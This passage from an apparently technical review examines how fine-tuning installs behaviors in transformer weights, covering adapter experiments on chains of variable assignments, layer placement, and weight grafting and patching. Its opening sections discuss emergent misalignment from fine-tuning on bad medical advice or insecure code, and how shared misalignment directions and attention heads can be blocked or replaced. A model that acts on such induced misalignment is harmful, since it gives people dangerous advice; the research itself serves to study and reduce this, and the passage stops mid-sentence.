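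This is compatible with the low similarity between seeds because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared trained vectors at the point where they enter the model. Soligo and colleagues compared the activations of whole models while they processed harmful and harmless answers, which include the frozen layers' response to the edits. Different edits can enter at different points and still lead to the same later state. The shared direction is therefore evidence that the fine-tuned models use the same later computation, which they probably inherited from their common starting point.

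A direction from one fine-tuned model can remove the behavior in another, but only for some pairs of datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues trained Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on several datasets. The directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In the model trained on medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. The data's format seems to be part of the reason. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rewriting the bad medical advice as code reduced the similarity with the original medical direction to 0.46.

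Even where the direction is shared, it reveals little about the trained matrix. Suppose one researcher trains a matrix in block 10 and another trains one in block 20, and both models develop the same direction in block 24. Removing that direction would stop the misalignment in both, which would show that both models depend on it at block 24, but not that either trained matrix wrote it. The more matrices that can be trained to produce the same direction, the less the direction reveals about any one of them.

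Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct come closer to testing this. Nadaf had the original model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and one as cautious, and extracted a small set of directions from the difference. Adding these directions to the untouched model raised its misalignment rate from 0% to as much as 45.4%, so they already had this effect before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf then blocked them during fine-tuning in two ways:

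| What was blocked | Misalignment without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| The directions in the activations | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Weight updates along the directions | 26.7% | 26.6% |

Blocking random directions in the activations left the rate at 27.5%. The second row shows the effect of preventing the matrices that write to the residual stream from learning to write along the shared directions. This made no difference, which suggests that the misalignment does not depend on the trained matrices writing those directions themselves.

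The comparison has weaknesses. The two rows come from runs that trained different sets of matrices. Blocking the activations also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the training domain, so it may have removed much more than the general misalignment. And blocking the directions in a model that was already misaligned removed only 36% of the misalignment.

To find the components that carry the shared effect, Haseeb and Tahir trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with adapters on the attention and MLP matrices. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far copying each head's output into the original model moved the activations toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. If each top five were drawn at random, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001. Next, while each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they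 replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, but in each model the selected heads did better than all ten random sets. This is fairly strong evidence that these heads carry much of the misalignment in the fine-tuned models, but it doesn't show that training them caused the misalignment. A head's output can change because its own matrices changed or its inputs from earlier layers did, and the replacement reverses both effects. To separate these effects, one could train only an earlier MLP matrix, leave every head frozen, and check whether the same heads still carry the behavior.

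## Can one trained layer start a computation that frozen layers carry out?

*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) trained a small adapter at one point in a transformer and left every attention head frozen. The model learned to solve problems that require passing information from token to token many times, although the adapter moves nothing between tokens. The researchers then blocked attention and removed heads to find out which frozen parts carried out the computation. The paper is a preprint dated September 30, 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

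### Following a chain of assignments

The model reads a short program and has to give the value that it prints. For example:

```
F = lamp
C = river
P = F
M = C
J = M
T = P
print(T)
```

The answer requires following T to P, P to F, and F to "lamp", which is a chain of three lines. The chain that starts with "river" is a distractor. In the line T = P, P is the pointer, and P = F is the parent line because it defines P. The names and nouns are random, so the model can't answer from memory. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on a similar task, and it learned a systematic way to follow chains up to four steps deep.

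Jin and colleagues tested models with ordinary pretraining instead. They define a model's reach as the longest chain it can follow with at least 80% accuracy, interpolating between the lengths they tested. On programs with three chains, the reach of 13 pretrained models ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines. The 32-layer and 64-layer versions of OLMo-3 both reached about 2.6 lines, so extra depth did not help much. When Qwen3-8B had to choose among the three nouns, its accuracy fell from 83.5% on three-line chains to 54% on four-line chains and 41.5% on five-line chains.

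### An adapter on the residual stream

Qwen3-8B has 36 blocks, which the paper calls layers and numbers from zero. Jin and colleagues inserted an adapter at the input of layer 14. At every token, it replaces the residual stream h with

sh + BAh

The matrices A and B have the same form as in LoRA, with rank 8, and s is a single number that rescales the whole stream. The adapter has 65,537 trained parameters, less than 0.01% of the model's total. After training, s was 1.0006, so nearly all of the adapter's effect came from BA. The training data were programs with two chains of up to 20 lines, and the training loss also penalized changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

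The adapter raised exact accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%, although these chains were longer than any in training. Exact accuracy requires the correct noun to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Adapters trained with two other seeds scored about 95%. Accuracy fell on programs unlike those in training. It was 76.5% at 24 lines when the lines of the two chains were mixed in a random order, and 58% at 16 lines when a third chain was added, compared with 17% and 8% for the original model.

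Part of the rise from 15.5% comes from a change in answer format. Choosing randomly between the two nouns would score 50%, so the original model must often have answered with something else. Learning to answer with one of the two nouns could account for the rise to about 50%, and following the chain accounts for the rest.

This adapter edits the residual stream, which differs from fine-tuning one matrix. *ReFT* (2024), which introduced this form of adapter, notes that the residual stream is "weightless", so LoRA has no weight matrix to update there. The edit changes the input to every matrix in layer 14 and all later layers.

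Jin and colleagues also trained rank-8 LoRA updates to the seven matrices of layer 14 (query, key, value, output, gate, up and down) and tested both methods on a new sample of 24-line programs. They repeated the comparison at layer 26.

| Trained part | Numbers trained | Accuracy at layer 14 | Accuracy at layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on the residual stream | 66,000 | 96.5% | 54.5% |
| Seven matrices of the layer | 606,000 | 90.0% | 52.5% |

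Training one layer's weights can therefore teach the model the behavior too, but the comparison doesn't show whether training just one of the seven matrices would have been enough. After training at layer 26 with either method, the model answered with one of the nouns but chose between them almost at random.

### How frozen layers pass the chain along

The adapter acts on each token separately. At the line T = P, it receives only what the residual stream already contains at that position, so only attention can look up the line that defines P.

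Jin and colleagues traced the process through the network by training linear probes to predict, from the stream at a line's pointer, which of two chains the line belongs to. They called a line readable if the probe was right at least 75% of the time. In the original model, the lines were readable only as far as line 4, from layer 17 onward. The final tokens of the prompt could follow another pointer or two, and a layer near 32 then copied the noun.

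The readable part grew much longer with the adapter. The table shows how far it extended in programs with sixteen-line chains. The last column gives the greatest distance up the chain at which a head in that layer clearly favored a line's own chain over the other chain.

| Layer | Readable through line | Lines gained | Attention distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
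| 19 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 21 | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| 22 | 16 | 3 | 7 |

No layer gained more lines than its attention distance. We would expect this if each line gets the information about which chain it belongs to by attending to an earlier line that already has it, a process the paper calls a relay. Layer 21, for example, can attend at most six lines up, and when it begins, the lines are readable through line 9. Line 13 can attend to line 9, which is four lines up, but line 16 can't, because line 9 is seven lines up.

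The model also needs some way to find the right earlier lines. At the line T = P in the example program, the search starts with the name P. Attending to the parent line supplies the name F, and a later head can then look for the line that defines F. Consistent with this, probes on the adapted model identified names three to seven lines up the chain, with accuracy falling from 0.41 to 0.14 (chance was 0.03). In the original model, accuracy for names more than two lines up never exceeded 0.19. Jin and colleagues caution that their tests narrow down the possible algorithms but don't identify a single one, and they don't know what the directions in A and B represent.

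### Cutting attention and removing heads

The experiments that interfere with attention are stronger evidence than the probes. In one, Jin and colleagues prevented each pointer from attending to its parent line in layers 14 to 22 of the adapted model. For comparison, they blocked attention to the corresponding lines of the other chain, and they also blocked attention to the parent line in layers 23 to 29. The table shows how often the model chose the right noun, where chance is 50%.

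| Blocked attention | 6 lines | 8 lines | 12 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the parent line, layers 14–22 | 53% | 48% | 55% |
| To the other chain | 99% | 93% | 90% |
| To the parent line, layers 23–29 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The adapted model needs the link from each line to its parent while the relay is advancing, but hardly uses it afterward. Since all the attention weights are frozen, an essential part of the computation takes place outside the adapter.

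Blocking a link affects every head in a layer at once. To test particular heads, they removed ten that attended to the parent line and, in a separate run, eight that attended further up the chain. They compared each removal with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The comparison used programs in which the two chains were randomly mixed.

| Heads removed | 8 lines | 12 lines | 16 lines |
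|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 87% | 89% |
| Ten that attend to the parent line | 55% | 46% | 53% |
| Ten random heads | 94% | 79% | 83% |
| Eight that attend further up | 79% | 68% | 65% |
| Eight random heads | 95% | 87% | 90% |

The controls are more thorough for Ouro-1.4B, a looped model that runs its 24 layers several times. With an adapter at layer 6 in every loop, the model could follow at least 24 lines after four loops. Removing the seven heads that attended furthest up the chain reduced its reach to 12.0 lines, while removing random heads left a reach of 22.0 or more in all twenty draws. Before the adapter was added, the three heads that attended furthest almost never favored their own chain beyond the parent line. Their weights did not change, so their new attention pattern must come from changes in their inputs.

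An even more direct test in Ouro is to apply the adapter in the first loop only, so that the later loops run exactly the original model. Without any adapter, Ouro's reach never exceeded 2.5 lines. With an adapter in the first loop only, its reach was 9.5 lines after two loops, 21.5 after three and about 25 after four. The first loop made lines 2 to 5 readable, the unmodified second loop made lines 6 to 11 readable, and the third finished the sixteen-line chain. This is very good evidence that the adapter can start a computation that frozen layers then continue without it.

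The adapter does more than switch the relay on with a constant signal. When Jin and colleagues trained a fixed vector at the same place in Ouro, its reach after four loops was 7.1 lines, compared with 26.7 for the adapter. A constant vector was much less effective here than in most of the out-of-context reasoning tasks. But the result doesn't seem to be stored in the directions the adapter writes. The probes were still about 95% accurate after all eight of those directions were removed from later states of the stream.

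None of these tests covers the version in which layer 14's seven matrices were trained, and Jin and colleagues say they have not established the relay there. Those matrices include the queries, keys and values, so training them can directly change how layer 14 moves information between tokens. One layer probably could not follow 24 lines by itself, and the near-chance result at layer 26 suggests that these matrices also depend on the frozen layers after them. Testing this would require repeating the attention cuts on this version.

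### What pretraining supplied

Jin and colleagues gave the same adapter training to three pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. With the adapter, the model's reach was about 1.5 lines after 21 billion tokens of pretraining, 10.2 after 84 billion, and 23.7 after 336 billion. Without the adapter, the reach stayed below two lines at all three checkpoints.

The adapter had the same size, position and training each time, so the improvement comes from the frozen weights. An adapter that followed the chains itself would have worked about equally well in all three versions. With its adapter, the earliest version could look up a value in a one-line chain (99%) but did little better than chance on two-line chains (58.5%), so it mainly lacked the ability to follow a link.

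The paper concludes from this that the ability is learned before the adapter is trained. This is true of the parts, such as heads that attend to the parent line, but the original models never followed a long chain in these tests. Ouro's reach stayed at 3.3 lines or less even with four solved examples in the prompt. No component of the original model therefore implemented 24-line chains. Pretraining supplied mechanisms for short chains that the adapter could extend.

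Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, similarly found that a model relied mostly on the attention heads it already used for a task, even after all its parameters were fine-tuned. They identified 72 heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on this task from 0.66 to 0.82. The fine-tuned model still scored 0.72 when all heads except these 72 were replaced by their average outputs, but only about 0.01 when random sets of heads were kept instead. Reaching 0.82 required additional heads.

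### Why layer 20 works and layer 21 does not

The adapter in Qwen3-8B works at many layers, but its reach drops sharply after layer 20. Jin and colleagues trained a new adapter at each position with the same data and settings. Moving it from layer 20 to layer 21 reduced the reach from 20.5 to 5.2 lines, and from 21.8 to 6.5 with a second seed. Position mattered much less before the drop, and adapters at layers 6 to 19 all solved between 75% and 90% of 24-line programs with unfamiliar variable names. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar drop, from 16.6 lines at layer 13 to 2.9 at layer 15.

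The mechanism continues past the sharp drop between layers 20 and 21. When an adapter at layer 14 has started the relay, layers 21 and 22 extend it from line 9 to line 16, yet an adapter at the input of layer 21 cannot start it. The layer near 32 that copies the noun is also essential, although it comes long after the last position where training works. Conversely, an adapter at layer 6 succeeds even though the additional lines in the traced model became readable only from layer 16 onward.

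The limit is the latest point at which a change still has enough useful layers after it. On the Jacobian account of access, success depends on what the frozen layers after the adapter do with its output. So even if fine-tuning works much better at certain layers, the difference may reflect access.

Results from looped models show that the number of remaining layers alone doesn't explain the limit. When Jin and colleagues applied an adapter at layer 20 of Ouro-1.4B only in the last loop, the reach was 2.6 lines, compared with 2.5 for the original model. When they applied one there in every loop, the reach after four loops was at least 24 lines, because the next loop runs the middle layers again. In Ouro-2.6B, which has 48 layers, an adapter in the last loop gave a reach of 9.6 lines at layer 12 but only 4.7 at layer 24, even though half of the layers still followed.

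Running the useful layers again also helps in a standard model. Jin and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B to work with repeated passes through layers 14 to 22. Accuracy on 64-line chains was 34% with a single pass, 66% with one repetition and 92% with two.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) described a related timing problem with facts that models know from pretraining. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model first identifies John Lennon, mostly in early layers, and then his spouse in later ones. If the first step finishes late, the remaining layers may lack the knowledge needed for the second. Copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the failed cases. That figure is an upper limit on what a practical method could gain, because a case counted as solved if any choice of layers worked.

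### Predicting the limit

If the limit depends on where the frozen layers follow pointers, it should be possible to find it without training an adapter. Jin and colleagues tried this with a variant of causal tracing. They redirected a pointer in a three-line chain instead of adding noise, for example by changing T = P to T = M, so that the answer changed. They then restored that pointer's original stream at one layer and measured how much of the original answer's advantage returned.

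Restoring the pointer works only in early layers, before later layers have read it. The cutoff is the first layer at which restoration recovers less than half of the effect, averaged over the pointers on lines two and three. In Qwen3-8B the cutoff was 20.5, which agrees with the observed limit, but that model was one of the five used to develop the prediction.

They then preregistered a test on four other models. The test would succeed if the cutoff came within one layer of the observed range in at least three of the four. The table also shows a simpler rule they preregistered for comparison, which places the limit at 45% of the model's depth.

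| Model | Layers | Last success and next position tested | Cutoff | 45% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 7 and 8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 20 and 22 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 24 and 27 | 23.0 | 21.6 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 64 | 22 and 26 | 19.0 | 28.8 |

The cutoff met the criterion in the first three models but not in OLMo-3-32B. Its average error, measured from the middle of each observed range, was 2.25 layers, compared with 3.45 for the 45% rule.

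The prediction is a modest success. Across all nine models, the cutoff's average error was 2.22 layers, compared with 2.27 for a rule that places the limit at 48% of depth. The comparison unfairly favors the 48% rule because Jin and colleagues chose that figure after seeing the results. Still, anyone choosing where to put an adapter would do about as well by starting just before the middle of the network. Because the two errors are so close, the prediction also adds little to the evidence that pointer reading sets the limit. The tests with looped models support that explanation better.

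### Multi-hop questions in ordinary text

Variable assignments are a synthetic task, so Jin and colleagues also trained new adapters on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In the main setting, the model received only the paragraphs with the needed facts. Qwen3-8B answered 52.9% of 900 questions correctly without an adapter.

| Adapter at layer | Change in percentage points |
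|---|---|
| 6 | +11.4 |
| 10 | +9.2 |
| 14 | +9.3 |
| 20 | +4.8 |
| 26 | +0.3 |
| 30 | −1.6 |

Training early layers again worked better, but the gains declined more gradually across layers than they did on the programs. The limit found on the programs also did not apply exactly. In Llama-3.1-8B, that limit was between layers 13 and 15, but an adapter at layer 16 still gained 10.1 points.

Ordinary LoRA on the weight matrices also worked better in the early layers of Qwen3-8B. Training the matrices in layers 0 to 20 gained 11.0 points, close to the 12.8 points from training those in every layer, while training only layers 21 to 35 gained 0.4. Training the first nine layers gained 9.0 points and training the last nine lost 3.1, so the larger number of layers in the early range doesn't explain the difference.

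The adapter may work quite differently on MuSiQue than in the relay. A fixed vector at layer 14 raised the MuSiQue score by 7.8 points, and the difference between it and the adapter was within the margin of error. In Ouro, a fixed vector had fallen far short on the programs. An adapter trained the same way on SQuAD, whose questions need only one step, did not improve MuSiQue scores, so the gain probably doesn't come only from learning the answer format. Jin and colleagues treat the benchmark as evidence about where to place an adapter and do not claim to have found a relay there.

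## What evidence would tie the behavior to the matrix?

One successful training run shows that training this matrix can install the behavior. Repeating the run on other matrices shows whether this one is unusual. To find out whether the matrix accounts for what ordinary fine-tuning changes, a researcher needs a model that was fine-tuned with every parameter free to change. Showing that the matrix implements the behavior also requires evidence about what the matrix computes.

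### Comparing locations on equal terms

A fair comparison trains the same number of parameters in each matrix, on the same examples and for the same number of steps, and repeats each run with several random seeds. Suppose the suspected matrix scores 0.80, a randomly chosen one scores 0.76, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.03. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2 ≈ 0.042, so a gap of 0.04 could easily be chance. With five seeds for each matrix, the standard deviation of the difference between their mean scores falls to 0.03 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.019, and the same gap would be fairly good evidence of a real difference.

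The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of random matrices in the comparison. If the suspected matrix is no different from n random ones, it still has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring highest. Outscoring nine random matrices is therefore weak evidence (p = 0.10), and reaching p = 0.05 requires outscoring nineteen.

Some of the comparison matrices should come from the same block as the suspected matrix or from a neighboring block. Matrices at other depths may have worse access to the information the behavior needs, just as an adapter could start following a chain of assignments only at certain depths. Outperforming only those matrices would be weak evidence that the suspected matrix implements the behavior.

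Using the same learning rate at every location can also favor some locations over others. In *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) distinguish how much of the needed correction an adapter at a given layer could supply from how strongly the adapter's input features vary between inputs. They found that earlier layers could often supply more of the correction but were harder to optimize.

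Suppose adapters at two layers each have one trainable weight, and each step of gradient descent multiplies a weight's remaining error by 1 − ηv, where η is the learning rate and v is the variance of the feature the adapter reads. With η = 0.1, the first layer's weight, with v = 1, has 12% of its error left after 20 steps, while the second's, with v = 0.01, has 98% left. The second layer looks as if it can't learn the task, but with a learning rate 100 times higher it would learn as fast as the first.

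Tuning the learning rate η doesn't always solve the problem. If one layer has to use both features, η must stay below 2, or the error on the first feature will grow. At η = 1, the weight on the second feature still has 82% of its error after 20 steps. A solution exists at this layer, but training would take several hundred steps to get close to it. Optimizers such as Adam reduce this difficulty but don't remove it. A layer can therefore still fail a matched comparison because training didn't reach a solution that exists there.

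### Differences that careful comparisons have found

Some comparisons do find that the choice of component matters. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares LoRA adapters on attention matrices with adapters on MLP matrices, with the learning rate tuned separately for each condition. It reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 attention adapters did significantly worse than rank-128 MLP adapters, although the two had about the same number of parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion). Adding the attention adapters to the MLP adapters brought no further improvement. The pattern was the same in a Qwen3 model with a different MLP design, on a small set of reasoning examples, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

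This helps fill a gap in Shao and Wu's evidence that reasoning happens in the attention output matrices, since they did not train the MLP matrices alone. But it compares kinds of matrix throughout the network, so it doesn't identify a specific location or show that the original model reasons in its MLP layers. Changing an MLP's up or gate projection can change which hidden units are active, and attention matrices may offer fewer useful changes of this kind.

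Other comparisons vary the depth of the layers being trained. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters in only the middle layers of OLMo2-7B. The model scored 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% when they trained adapters in every layer. Training only the bottom 20% or top 20% of layers reduced performance. They saw the same tendency in two larger OLMo2 models and in Mistral-7B, and concluded that effective alignment is "architecturally localized rather than distributed".

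The result does not fully support the conclusion. The all-layer adapters could have expressed the better solution, as in the out-of-context reasoning experiments, so they did worse because of how training went. The middle range may also have contained more layers than either edge, since the paper describes it as running from 20% to 80% of the depth.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues also compared the original models with their publicly released fine-tuned versions. The weights and activations had changed most in the last layers, but training only the top layers worked worse than training only the middle ones. A researcher would therefore locate the behavior at the end of the network if they judged by where ordinary training changes the model most, but in the middle if they judged by where restricted training works best.

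The best layers to adapt also depend on the goal. Xu, Liang and colleagues found no universal rule for placing adapters. In Qwen3-8B, adapters in only five layers performed 9% to 17% worse than adapters in all layers, but trained 55% to 75% faster. An engineer might accept the worse performance for faster training. But the result also means that a few well-chosen layers could provide most of the benefit even if other layers could do the same.

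### Equalizing the size of the updates

Later layers usually change more during fine-tuning. This may be because they hold the new behavior, or simply because training takes larger steps there. Billa (2026) tested the simpler explanation in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*.

The same learning rate can produce very different relative changes in different matrices. Suppose an optimizer moves every entry of a matrix by about 0.00001 per step. If the entries are typically 0.02 in size, each step changes the matrix by 0.05%. If they are typically 0.005, the change is 0.2%, four times as large. Differences in the gradients can widen this gap.

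Billa used 290 fixed inputs to measure how much a model's activations changed at seven depths. The measure was Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after rotating the new activations to match the old ones as closely as possible. A straight line fitted to the seven distances has a positive slope if the change tends to increase toward the output. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, which covered nine models, including two that are not transformers. It was also positive in all 12 combinations of model and objective that Billa tested with six larger models.

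In further runs, Billa rescaled the update after every training step so that

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

for every layer. Each update kept its direction, but all layers now changed by the same proportion. The table shows the slopes for two of the training objectives. One is ordinary next-token prediction. The other, SimCSE, trains the model to produce similar vectors for two versions of the same text and different vectors for different texts.

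| Model | Objective | Ordinary training | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Next token | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-125m | SimCSE | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Next token | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| GPT-2 medium | SimCSE | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | Next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-160m | SimCSE | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Next token | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| CodeGen-350M | SimCSE | 0.397 | −0.146 |

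The steepest profile in the table, from GPT-2 medium trained with SimCSE, disappeared completely. To a researcher who had seen only the ordinary run, that profile would have seemed excellent evidence that the new behavior was implemented in the last layers.

The result also depended on how the blocks are built. In OPT, GPT-2 and BERT, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it, and the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases. In Pythia and CodeGen, attention and the MLP read the same stream in parallel, and Billa counts 2 positive slopes out of 8, leaving out a third that was barely positive at 0.018. The difference narrowed in models with 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, where both designs kept a positive slope for next-token prediction.

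A slope that remains under the control is harder to interpret than one that disappears. The activations at a late layer include the effects of every earlier change, so they could change most even if each layer contributed equally. Equal relative updates also don't have equal effects on the output, because normalization and the later layers can amplify or cancel them. The control can rule out one explanation for a layer profile, but a slope that remains doesn't establish where a behavior is implemented.

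One-matrix experiments would benefit from recording the relative size of the final update to each matrix. If training the suspected matrix produces the behavior after a 2% change, and training the others fails to produce it after a 0.1% change, the difference in results probably reflects the training settings more than the matrices.

### Copying weights from a fully fine-tuned model

The comparisons so far concern where training can install a behavior when the researcher restricts which weights it can change. Weight grafting starts with a model fine-tuned without that restriction. The researcher copies selected fine-tuned weights into the original model and checks whether that model now shows the behavior. The researcher then repeats the test, copying all the fine-tuned weights except those.

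Nief and colleagues made this more precise by choosing token positions as well as weights. Their method processes a prompt one token at a time and can use fine-tuned matrices at one position and original matrices at the next. Later positions attend to the keys and values that the chosen matrices produced. Grafting weights in this way changes only what the selected matrices add to the residual stream, so it preserves the information already there from earlier layers, which replacing an activation can erase.

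They fine-tuned four models with between 1.2 and 2.8 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Gemma 1.1, Pythia and GPT-2 XL) on articles and questions about invented films with real actors. The models learned which actors had appeared together in these films. The main test prompt had the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and an answer counted as correct if the right co-star was among the five most probable next tokens.

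| Positions using fine-tuned weights | Result |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and the last token | Nearly full accuracy in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, much weaker in Pythia and GPT-2 XL |
| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Everything except the name and the last token | Near zero in all four models |
| Everything except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |

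These results suggest that the fine-tuned model can produce the co-star's name by two routes. It can add information about the co-star while processing the first actor's name, which later layers then pass on. It can also retrieve the co-star at the last token, even if the original model processed the first actor's name. In Gemma, the second route alone gave about 50% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full fine-tuned model.

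The near-zero result shows that the other positions could not produce the answer by themselves. But in this prompt those positions contain only "starred in a movie", so the model had few other ways to produce it. Nief and colleagues found similar results with a question whose last word was "named", which suggests that the last position mattered rather than the word "with". They also found a similar but weaker pattern after training Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films.

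### Which matrices carried the new facts?

Grafting all weights at a position doesn't separate the effect of one matrix from another's. To do that, Nief and colleagues trained two more kinds of model. They used the fact that a model trained on "A starred with B" often can't answer when the question starts with B. The task model learned each pair in only one direction, while the relation model learned both. Both models had therefore learned the same names and sentence forms, but only the relation model could answer the reversed question.

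They then copied weights from the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, copying the attention output matrix and the whole MLP worked nearly as well as copying all the attention and MLP matrices. Copying the MLP without the output matrix was clearly worse. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. In Llama, which has 16 layers, the last quarter still contains four output matrices and twelve MLP matrices, so the evidence doesn't tie the effect to one matrix.

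The query, key and value matrices hardly mattered in this comparison, but only because the task model already had suitable ones. When the graft started from the original pretrained model, it also needed the task model's attention matrices at the first actor's name and at the last token. So whether a matrix appears to carry the new behavior depends on the model it is copied into, and a different starting model could have made the query matrices look much more important.

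### Why grafting tests more than one-matrix training

After full fine-tuning, copying a few of the trained matrices into the original model can fail to reproduce the behavior. If those few reproduce most of the change, this shows that training concentrated the change in them, even though the optimizer was free to use any matrix. After one-matrix fine-tuning, the same test always succeeds, because copying the only matrix that changed recreates the fine-tuned model.

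The result supports the difference claim for those matrices, but it may not be the whole explanation, because matrices can interact. Suppose full fine-tuning changed two components, A and B, and raised a score from 5% to 95%.

| Fine-tuned components | Score if either is enough | Score if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| A only | 95% | 5% |
| B only | 95% | 5% |
| Both | 95% | 95% |

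If either component A or component B is enough, copying the fine-tuned A into the original model produces the behavior and makes A look fully responsible, but restoring the original A in the fine-tuned model changes nothing because B still works. If both are necessary, copying A has no effect, but restoring the original A removes the behavior. A researcher who runs only one of these tests can miss an important component or credit one component with the whole behavior. Both patterns appear in the film experiments, where some answers needed both routes and others needed only one.

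Testing every combination is impossible in practice, since even 30 matrices have more than a billion subsets. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small part of the combinations, and that components could cancel each other undetected. A mixture of two models can also behave unlike either of them. Some of the grafted models in their study gave most of the probability to common tokens such as "the", so a failed graft may mean that the copied matrix didn't work well with the weights around it.

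Grafting also can't locate a mechanism in the original model for facts it had not learned, such as those about the invented films. For a behavior that the original model could already produce in some contexts, grafting shows what training changed, but the mechanism this change triggered may lie entirely in the unchanged part of the model. Finally, full fine-tuning is only one way to produce the behavior. A different learning rate or optimizer might have put the change elsewhere, as Billa's results suggest.

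### Components that start, gather and carry out a behavior

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined grafting with activation replacement to distinguish where training changed the weights from where that change becomes visible. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, y = w₂(w₁x), with x = 1. In the original model, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, so the output is 2. Fine-tuning changes only w₁, to 3, and the output becomes 6.

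Copying the second step's output from the fine-tuned model into the original gives 6, so the second step looks fully responsible. But copying the second step's weight still gives 2, because training didn't change w₂. Copying the first step's weight gives 6. Replacing activations shows where the new information passes, while replacing weights shows where training changed the model.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to pairs of original and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They studied six formatting instructions, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. For each instruction, they ran the tuned model with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between its activations at one layer. They used the resulting vector to represent the internal state that makes the model follow the instruction.

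They scored each component by how much it restored this state in the original model. If the original model's similarity to the vector is 0.2, the tuned model's is 0.8, and copying one component raises the original to 0.35, the component restores

(0.35 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.25

of the difference. The components were attention heads and single hidden units of the MLP layers, which the paper calls neurons.

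For the instruction to use capital letters, activation replacement identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight replacement identified mostly neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads greatly reduced performance, but copying their weights into the original model restored little of it. Removing the early neurons reduced performance even further, and copying their weights restored much more. Sun, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are likely sources of the signal, that the middle heads gather and route it, and that later neurons carry out the instruction.

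The link between the first two groups has some direct support. On average, about 35% of the neurons traced as supplying the 20 most important heads had also been found by weight replacement. For the best-matching head in each task, the overlap averaged 54% to 57%.

The contrast between heads and neurons may be partly due to the method. Weight Patching copies all of a neuron's weights but only the query and output parts of a head, because some models share keys and values between heads. Training changes to keys and values therefore could not raise a head's score. The score also depends on a vector from the tuned model, and the six instructions were the ones whose vectors worked well enough.

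Each neuron has weights in the gate, up and down projections, and the researchers ranked the neurons again using the weights from only one or two of these matrices. The gate or up projection alone recovered much of the original ranking, but the down projection alone did considerably worse. In these experiments, the change was mostly in what activated the neurons, and less in what they wrote to the residual stream. Successfully fine-tuning only the down projection would not have revealed this.

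Exact tests of this kind are slow. For Llama-2-13B, patching every neuron separately would take about 20 days of computation per task, so the researchers used a gradient-based estimate that takes 28 seconds. It multiplies each weight's actual change by the score's sensitivity to that weight, like the first-order formula for access. In that model, only 49% of the 1,000 neurons it ranked highest matched the exact ranking. An estimate like this can suggest candidates, but a claim about a particular component requires the exact test.

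### Parts of a matrix, and random edits

A single matrix usually does many unrelated things, so calling it the location of one behavior may be too coarse. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) breaks a matrix into many rank-1 components, each of which reads the input along one direction, writes along another, and is active only on some tokens. It divides one down projection in Gemma-2-2B into 36,864 components, of which about 32 are active at a time. The researchers chose these numbers, but such a division at least makes it possible to say which part of the matrix a behavior uses.

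The weights alone don't determine the division. For example,

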